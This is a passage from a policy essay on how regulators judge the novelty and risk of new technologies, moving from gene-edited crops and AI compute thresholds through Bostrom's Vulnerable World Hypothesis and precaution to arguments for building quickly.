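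In 2020, the agriculture department tried to bring its rules closer to the official principle by exempting some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Reviews under the new system took about 41 days on average. Critics objected that most engineered plants would escape oversight, and a federal court struck the rule down in December 2024. According to Mondaq, the court found that both the exemptions and the department's failure to use its separate authority over noxious weeds were arbitrary. The older rules are back in use, and the department has announced plans for another revision.

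European Union law looked first at how an organism was made. A 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and authorisation for genetically modified organisms but exempts some older methods of causing mutations. For decades, breeders had used radiation or chemicals to alter the DNA of seeds at random and kept the useful results. A French farmers' union went to court over whether gene editing should have the same exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). *EU law and genetic mutations* (Garnett and Beck, 2018) illustrates the case with a CRISPR-edited cabbage that the Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson had grown in his garden and served with pasta before the ruling.

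The ruling oddly requires authorisation for a plant with a single known edit but not for one with many unknown mutations caused by radiation. The judges relied on experience, as a test of novelty should, but it was experience with the method rather than the plant. According to Agence Europe, they reasoned that direct changes to a plant's genes can have the same effects as inserting foreign genes, and that the new techniques produce varieties far faster and in far greater numbers than the old ones. The argument about numbers is better than it first appears. If one new variety in 10,000 causes serious harm, a hundred varieties carry about a 1 percent chance of at least one such case, and 10,000 carry about a 63 percent chance. Officials who examine one plant at a time can't see this increase in overall risk, because no single plant has become more dangerous.

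In June 2026 the EU partly reversed its position. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates a category of edited plants that officials will treat like conventional ones. Each targeted edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or delete any number. A plant may have at most three edits in any sequence that codes for a protein, not counting those in the non-coding stretches inside it, and at most 20 edits in total for each set of chromosomes. A plant with two sets may therefore have 40 edits, and bread wheat, which has six, may have 120. Separate criteria cover genes taken from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop.

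A developer planning a field trial will file DNA data and a description of the traits with a national authority, which has 30 working days to prepare a report. The European Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the national authority decides within a further 10 working days. Otherwise, the Commission decides after consulting the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Developers who go straight to market apply to EFSA instead. Plants that do not meet the criteria remain under the stricter rules.

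Counting changed DNA letters is a crude way to measure novelty, since a single change can alter a protein and a large deletion may have no effect. The law partly corrects for this by also considering the product, excluding plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. It does not cover fungi, so the mushroom that the US allowed without a full assessment in 2016 would still need one in Europe.

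The old system treated plants that meet the criteria as new and held them back, though they were familiar. According to the regulation, laboratories cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with an identical DNA sequence. Yet the new rules will apply only from July 2028, ten years after the judgment, according to the European Commission. The value of what Europeans lost is hard to estimate, because nobody knows which varieties breeders would have sold. The new law passed by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). Organic farming groups still object to the lack of labels for consumers and to patents that could concentrate control of seeds, but neither objection depends on whether the plants are biologically new.

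### Computing power and AI models

AI regulators have no long safety record to rely on, and no established theory predicts what a larger model will be able to do. Legislators in the EU and California settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins, whereas the patent measures of novelty need ten years of hindsight.

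Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence. The developer of a designated model has to test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to release it.

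California's SB 53 (2025) defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Developers determine for themselves whether a model qualifies. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new one or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

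Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Further training by the original developer usually counts as part of the same model's life, however much it changes the model. Small changes could also accumulate, as they can in medical devices. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent and compare their work only with the model they received, the total compute grows by a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, without any of them crossing the threshold.

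A test based on training compute can miss a large gain in ability, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It made R1 from its earlier model V3 by rewarding correct answers, and R1 learned to work through problems at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on a demanding American mathematics contest, compared with 39.2 percent for V3. The company also reported that the extra training took about 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours used for V3.

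V3 was well below the EU threshold. A common approximation of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Had the EU's present rules applied at the time, R1 would have counted as a continuation of V3, and neither would have triggered the presumption. The jump in ability was large, but the compute count barely rose. R1 wasn't entirely new, since OpenAI had released a similar kind of model a few months before, and no known disaster followed from the gap in the rules.

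As the industry grows, regulators who use a fixed threshold become more likely to make the opposite mistake, treating familiar kinds of models as new. GPT-4 was among the first models trained with more than 10^25 operations in 2023, and by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A threshold that once identified models beyond anyone's experience gradually comes to measure only their size. The European Commission can raise the threshold to correct this, but a model may remain dangerous after it has become familiar.

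### Which mistake each test guards against

No test can avoid both mistakes completely, so legislators have to choose which to tolerate more of. Full review is worthwhile when q × H is greater than C, where q is the probability that a familiar-looking product is really new in a harmful way, H is the harm if it passes, and C is the cost of a full review. Take the $2.5 billion hip settlement as a rough value for H, and assume that full approval costs $20 million more than a 510(k) clearance. If one device in 1,000 is a hidden hazard, full review prevents an average loss of $2.5 million per device, which is less than the added cost. If the figure is one in 50 for a class of permanent implants, full review prevents an average loss of $50 million per device, well above the added cost. Shapiro's view can therefore be right for most devices even if Redberg's is right for hips.

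The 510(k) route is mainly meant to avoid delaying familiar devices. Legislators accepted that some new devices would get through as well, and the real error was leaving permanent implants on that route for decades. The aviation rule had the opposite purpose of preventing manufacturers from amending a 1967 certificate forever without meeting newer standards. But the exceptions and the cost of pilot training gave Boeing strong reasons to make changes look small.

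Europe's original crop law was designed to prevent anything new from being treated as familiar, which predictably led to long delays for harmless gene edits. The 2026 regulation accepts slightly more risk of missing something new when edits are small, but otherwise keeps the old priority. The AI thresholds are set high to spare small developers, so they are more likely to exclude a dangerous small model than to burden a harmless one. The European Commission can correct such an omission by designating a model individually, but SB 53 gives California's officials no equivalent power.

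In the hip and MAX cases, the manufacturer also wrote the description that officials used for the comparison. DePuy could choose its predicates, and Boeing could present MCAS as part of an older system. A developer has less freedom in how it describes training compute, because an auditor with access to its records can check the count. The auditor would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

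## The case for restraint when harm cannot be undone

The failures of the metal hips and the 737 MAX both led to corrections, which came too late to help the people already harmed but made later patients and passengers safer. Trial and error works this way as long as the first serious error leaves most people alive and able to act on the lesson. The argument for restraint is strongest for technologies whose first serious error might kill most people or leave them unable to correct it.

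### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls bring both benefits and harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back in the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

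His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries think their security is at stake.
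- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know how bad things must get before they outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. His definition therefore includes some disasters from which a civilization could recover, although the deaths could not be undone.

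He regards the hypothesis as an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

The best known of Bostrom's scenarios is "easy nukes" (his Type-1), in which he asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, on a walk he took out of annoyance after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

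Energy is no obstacle. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Secrecy would not have lasted, because Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stay silent without telling them why, and once enough people knew the secret, one of them would probably have published it (a case of the "unilateralist's curse").

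The danger depends on how many people could make such a weapon. Suppose one person in a million would use one. If 100,000 people could make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 10 percent. If ten million could, the chance is above 99.99 percent. Licensing laboratories and screening their staff can therefore reduce the risk a lot while a technology is still difficult to use, but much less once it is easy.

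In the "safe first strike" scenario (Type-2a), destruction stays difficult, but powerful actors gain a reason to choose it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first might have expected to survive. Each government would then have had reason to fire out of fear that the other was about to.

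Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b) could happen without any powerful actor. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving, heating and farming might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. Each person would have gained a little by carrying on and done almost no harm alone. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1 percent of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into something ruinous.

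Bostrom's last type of vulnerability (Type-0) is plain bad luck. In his "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible. He reserves the category for cases where even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead, because they sincerely believed the benefits outweighed the risk.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

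The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had to consider a risk of this last kind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. The heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, releasing energy that would fuse more of them, until the whole atmosphere or ocean had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a reaction, usually attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

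Fire spreads if burning material heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied the same test to air in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate, most of which would escape because air is transparent. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

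"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, found that the safety margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose only about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained from fusion. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature, and in a larger volume another effect would have drained still more energy. But the report also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. The Trinity test had already taken place in July 1945. James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's senior administrators, was so surprised by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

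Later work supports the calculation. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. Igniting an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Bostrom worries that a calculation like this could contain a hidden mistake. He points to Castle Bravo, whose yield was more than double the prediction. An error that large would have exceeded a margin of 1.6. His point depends only on the size of the error, not on his disputed lithium-7 explanation for it. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Bravo's predicted yield was a best estimate, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues calculated a worst case.

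Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the worry more precise in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and when it is flawed the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so having independent people check it helps more than refining the calculation.

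If the physicists had instead found a 1 percent chance of ignition and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter, Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. That would make the case less like an accident and more like "safe first strike", in which decision-makers knowingly run the risk because of a rival. Compton reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. A small group inside a secret programme chose the limit, whatever it was, for everyone on Earth.

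### Relinquishment and what would replace it

Joy wanted people to give up research in three dangerous fields. Bostrom considers the broader proposal to stop all technological development and finds it "exceedingly unpromising". It would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. Even if they did, permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose nearly all its potential.

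He does support giving up particular lines of work. His example is laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium that could need less energy and smaller plants than existing methods. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bomb material. But selective restraint works only against dangers that somebody has foreseen, and other countries may not join in.

He thinks more general protection would require two capacities that the world lacks. *Preventive policing* would let a state stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction, which would deal with most versions of easy nukes. *Global governance* would let the world hold states to agreements even when they had strong reasons to break them, which would deal with safe first strike and worse global warming. Some dangers would require both, since a single country that refused to police its laboratories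 could expose everyone else.

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officials investigate what it finds. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also argues that waiting for a clear threat before building the system could be fatal, because construction would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. One compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

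Bostrom says that his argument, which many readers have taken for a recommendation, gives one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that he has not weighed it against the reasons against doing so. A comment on the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* adds that his strongest statement about surveillance applies only in a world where one malicious use of a biotechnology could start a pandemic that kills billions.

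### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and environmentalists had been arguing about uncertain, irreversible harm long before Bostrom wrote his paper. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle still lets governments weigh the costs, and it doesn't specify how much they must do.

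The Wingspread Statement is much stronger. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew it up at a 1998 conference in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

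The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is "paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, so a rule against risky options forbids all of them, including doing nothing and the regulation itself. Strict drug testing protects patients from bad medicines but also delays good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they focus on some risks, typically unfamiliar ones, and ignore others.

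The atomic bomb illustrates his objection. A strict reading of Wingspread would have forbidden the Trinity test, since the physicists could not prove beyond doubt that the air would not burn. But stopping would also have risked human health if Germany had been close to a bomb. Germany was nowhere near one, but the Americans did not know that in 1942.

Defenders of the strong form of the principle can answer that it was meant only for new activities, so doing nothing doesn't need to pass the test. This avoids contradiction by favoring the status quo, which is reasonable if the present is fairly safe and people understand its dangers, but not if a disease is killing people while a vaccine waits for approval.

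Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes, which he developed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). In its mildest form, it requires only that regulators count an unlikely disaster at its full expected value. For example, Compton's limit was reportedly a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the expected loss at that limit would be about 7,000 lives, which a planner who rounded the chance down to zero would ignore. This figure doesn't include anyone born later.

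A stronger version adds a margin of safety, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires. The strongest version applies when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Regulators may then use *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein attaches conditions to this, including attention to the precaution's burdens and the new risks it creates. Without these conditions, maximin could justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a merely imagined disaster.

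His principle is therefore easy to apply to a safe precaution that takes little effort, such as asking a second team to check the ignition calculation, but much harder to apply to the High-tech Panopticon, whose own worst case is terrible.

### Doubts about the trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Many people in the technology industry were then saying that guns, germs, planes and computers were letting small groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not seen a data series showing this for any of those harms. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg calculated that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon score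 about the same on one index of lethality per dollar.

A reader of the post noted that a thief doesn't pay for a weapon's development, so cost may be the wrong measure. Still, Hanson is right that people often assert but seldom show that small groups are becoming more destructive. If this had been happening steadily for a century, we should see it in the number of people they kill.

The lack of a trend is weaker evidence about black balls. Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one exception, and easy nukes would have arrived without a gradual rise beforehand. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 major inventions and none was black. If every draw has the same independent chance of being black, that record rules out a chance above about 0.3 percent per draw at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The record is compatible with no risk at all, but also with a 0.3 percent chance per draw, which would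 leave humanity only a 5 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 draws.

Hanson's other objection is that "bad cases make bad law", a phrase lawyers use to warn against basing general rules on extreme examples. He suggests that for every unlikely catastrophe that would justify more government, there may be another that would justify less, and that nobody knows how to weigh them. He therefore faults Bostrom for looking for neglected benefits of governance but not neglected dangers. Bostrom left those dangers out because he considered them well known. But people know them only from ordinary governments, since nobody has lived under a global one.

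### Knowledge as a defence

A more optimistic reply is that research also produces defences. The science that could help someone design a pathogen also gives doctors vaccines and tests. On this view, a black ball is dangerous only until a defence arrives, and faster invention shortens the wait. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in ten years and a defence in 20. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in five years and ten, so the world would be exposed for five years instead of ten.

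This is a good argument about dangers that build up over time. It doesn't help if the first use is ruinous. It also doesn't help if institutions need a fixed number of years to adapt, because earlier arrival then makes things worse. The argument also assumes that an antidote exists. Bostrom doubts that one exists for nuclear weapons, and thinks destruction could keep its advantage over protection however far technology advances.

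Nielsen calls the optimistic view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds, roughly, that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. He notes that most people who favour rapid progress assume this without arguing for it. He also agrees with the optimists that no technology is dangerous in isolation. Fire, for example, became much easier to live with once towns had flame-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes.

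Nielsen worries mainly about what people don't yet know. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally smothers fire, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a flame. Once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight, since burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, the inhabitants' scientific progress would have created a danger that their long record of safety gave no sign of.

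### Surveillance as an irreversible harm

The most serious objection to Bostrom's remedy is that it could be the catastrophe. States have killed far more people than lone fanatics have. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, which exceeds Bostrom's 15 percent threshold when applied to Cambodia alone, though the deaths were a far smaller share of the world's population. Their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. A world government would have no neighbour to invade it, and with a complete record of everyone's movements it could arrest opponents before they could organise.

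In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. The figure is only a guess, but lasting tyranny belongs among the irreversible harms, so the precautionary principle applies to surveillance as much as to the inventions it is supposed to detect.

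Bostrom concedes most of this. He describes a standby system as "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He replies that a frightened government might build something worse during a crisis, so a careful system built in calmer times could lower the overall risk of tyranny. That is possible, but it depends on careful people controlling the system for as long as the danger lasts.

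If permanent tyranny is about as bad as devastation, universal surveillance is justified only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. A system that cut the chance of devastation by two percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three would not be worth building even if it were free. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect, so the case for universal surveillance is currently much weaker than the case for monitoring a few dangerous materials and laboratories, where mistakes are easier to reverse.

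In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could also create the people it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that repression radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance could increase the threat. He would rather put effort into resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalisation. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how often it happens.

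Bostrom had already explained why the number of such people may matter less than it seems. Suppose a new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or ten million, and so on up to everyone alive, with each power of ten equally likely. That range spans about four powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be killers saves civilization only if the weapon's strength is within a factor of two of the borderline. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving their number helps in roughly 0.3/4, or 7.5 percent, of cases. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 percent. The same arithmetic limits the harm if surveillance doubled their number, so it weakens both Ćirković's warning and his remedy.

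Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that protects liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet has done him much less harm. Bostrom suggests a system that would work only with the permission of several independent parties and would reveal only the information a particular decision required. Both ideas are worth developing, but neither has a working example at anything like the necessary scale.

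### Changing the order of inventions

*Differential technology development* is a middle course between a general halt and a general rush. It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom proposed the principle in 2002. It can work even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order still matters. For example, a vaccine is worth much more if it arrives a year before a new pathogen than a year after.

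Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a more practical proposal in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing early. *Safety* technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a reactor. *Defensive* technologies protect against harm from other technologies, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. *Substitutes* provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar panels do for coal. Governments already promote substitutes when they subsidise low-emission energy, so the idea is less unusual than it seems from Bostrom's examples.

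Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related approach called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants builders to speed up work on technologies that favour defence and don't require a central authority, such as better indoor air filtration, secure software, resilient local infrastructure and tools that help people judge what they read. He shares Bostrom's concern about catastrophe but fears the world government that might prevent it. Most of his programme involves no institutional restraint, but in a follow-up essay in 2025 he added a last resort for AI, a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

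Both approaches leave open who would pay. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good. A company that sells filters to clean indoor air also protects people who never bought them, so it earns less than its product is worth to society. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, as a carbon tax does, but admits that taxing a harm that has not happened yet is much harder.

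Both approaches also depend on difficult forecasts. Forecasters have to recognise a dangerous technology before it exists, and even Rutherford got the most important question in nuclear physics wrong when he was probably the field's leading scientist. They have to know which inventions depend on which others, since cheaper ways of making vaccines may also make pathogens easier to produce. They also have to judge whether an invention favours defence. Even a missile shield may make attack more likely, because a country that has one may worry less about retaliation if it strikes first.

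Ćirković thinks researchers can learn much of this by mapping which technologies lead to which, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. He answers doubters with a list of experts who wrongly called something impossible, including Orville Wright on flying from New York to Paris. The list supports his critics at least as much, because it shows how badly experts forecast. An attacker could also use a good map to see where to look, which is the same dilemma Szilard faced.

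Restraint based on even quite accurate forecasts would delay many harmless projects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 research projects are dangerous, and forecasters correctly flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 9 dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of the delayed projects would be dangerous. Some of the 99 harmless projects might be defences that the policy was supposed to speed up.

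Buterin's version suffers less from such mistakes. Funding a defence that turns out to be unnecessary wastes money, whereas people could die if a defence they need is blocked. Some defences also work without a precise forecast of which pathogen is coming. Clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, for example, would help against almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered. Nobody has proposed a comparable defence against easy nukes, and for a danger like that the choice is still between keeping the knowledge from spreading and monitoring the people who have it.

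## The case for building quickly and the cost of delay

A regulator who blocks a needed vaccine can cause as many deaths as a careless developer, but nobody can identify the people the vaccine would have saved. People who favour building quickly argue that governments therefore count the harm from new technology and overlook the harm from restraint. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further, arguing that restraint often leaves people less safe.

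### Safety through trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and preventing it. *Resilience* means coping with harms as they appear and learning from them. Anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and competent organisations, which people can use against dangers nobody predicted.

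According to Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

Aaron Wildavsky opposed allowing a new technology only after it is proven harmless, a policy he called "trial without error". Suppose a city bans a new kind of heating boiler until its maker proves it harmless. The maker cannot prove that without installing some, so residents keep their old boilers. The ban protects them from any unknown danger in the new boiler, but some of them stay exposed to carbon monoxide leaking from the old ones.

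Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays stable as a whole because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, companies' bankruptcies provide lessons for the rest of the economy. He added that backups protect a system only if one part's failure doesn't bring down the others. Short considers this condition critical because large, tightly connected systems often don't meet it.

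The other half of Wildavsky's theory is that wealth makes people safer. In *Richer is Safer* (1981), he used British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, he quoted the lawyer Peter Huber's calculation that a 15 percent rise in income would reduce a 45-year-old male manufacturing worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

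If wealth protects people, an expensive safety rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. Wildavsky therefore wanted every such rule to pass a minimum test. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* describes this test as whether the rule saves more people than it kills. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that each $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one extra death. By that estimate, a rule that cost $1.5 billion and saved 60 lives would cause about 100 deaths and fail the test.

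That estimate is shaky, because illness also makes people poor and the two effects are hard to separate. The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates tended to fall in recessions, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link from income to survival. Short objects to Wildavsky's related inference that new technologies must do more good than harm, since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving. Short credits some of the improvement to governments, which were also monitoring public health during those years. Public works such as sewers require a decision to build them as well as the money.

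### Permission as the default

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, turned Wildavsky's theory into a rule for regulators. They should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they appear, and anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance should have to justify the restriction. His examples include taxi commissions' attempts to stop Uber and the FDA's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. Thierer says his position is not absolutist and accepts restrictions that pass a rigorous benefit-cost analysis.

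The philosopher Max More also put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) asks decision-makers to estimate what people lose when they abandon a technology, to treat natural and technological risks alike, and to set a date for reconsidering each restriction. Treating the risks alike is probably the most useful requirement, because a regulator who would reject a new malaria treatment for falling short of perfect safety might approve it after comparing its risks with those of malaria. In a commentary on More's principle, Econlib (2007) described prevented progress, which people never see, as a loss equal to any visible one.

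The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the most sweeping case against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His argument leaves out any people AI might kill. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus complains that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees with him.

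Andreessen's one piece of economic evidence is William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value their technologies create. If so, builders have too little reason to invent things that would benefit everyone. But whether they also take too many risks depends on their share of the losses, which the figure doesn't measure. A builder who receives 2 percent of the gains will favour the same projects as society if they also bear 2 percent of the losses, but will favour some projects that society should reject if they bear almost none. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes this gap between builders' share of the gains and their share of the losses.

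These writers combine four claims: delay kills people who are easy to overlook, foresight is poor, regulators have lopsided incentives, and established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Each could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies. A legislature can change a regulator's incentives without abandoning regulation, and it can exempt small companies from rules that favour large ones. Poor foresight more directly supports a general presumption in favour of trying things.

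### Poor foresight

Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* collects embarrassing forecasts. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people cannot predict a technology's social effects early on and cannot easily control the technology once they discover them. Yet his own predictions included a collapse of agriculture through chemical damage to the soil, and world cereal production has more than doubled since. In 1906 a British royal commission on the motor car gave much of its attention to dust from unpaved roads.

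Public attitudes were also a poor guide. In a 1969 poll, most Americans thought that babies conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would be "against God's will". By 1978, a month after the first such baby was born, 60 percent approved of it. More than a million American children have since been born through IVF. The US government stopped funding IVF research in the 1970s, but this mild restraint didn't block the technology because private clinics could still go ahead.

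Leaded petrol is a counterexample to the argument for relying on trial and error. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that it would poison the public. Companies sold it anyway, and the United States did not ban it in ordinary cars until 1996. The experts were right, but trial and error took about seventy years to correct the mistake. Leaded petrol harmed millions of people, few of whom could connect their own illness or their child's lower test scores with it. Resilience depends on somebody noticing the error, and by then an industry may be profiting from it.

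### Captured rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Fixed compliance costs can favor the largest companies even if they didn't lobby for them. If complying with a rule costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up may have to close. After the US tightened its drug laws in 1962, smaller American companies dropped out of drug discovery.

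Andreessen made this argument about AI in another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared sincere advocates of regulation to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from it. California's SB 53 partly addresses his objection by requiring safety frameworks only from the largest developers.

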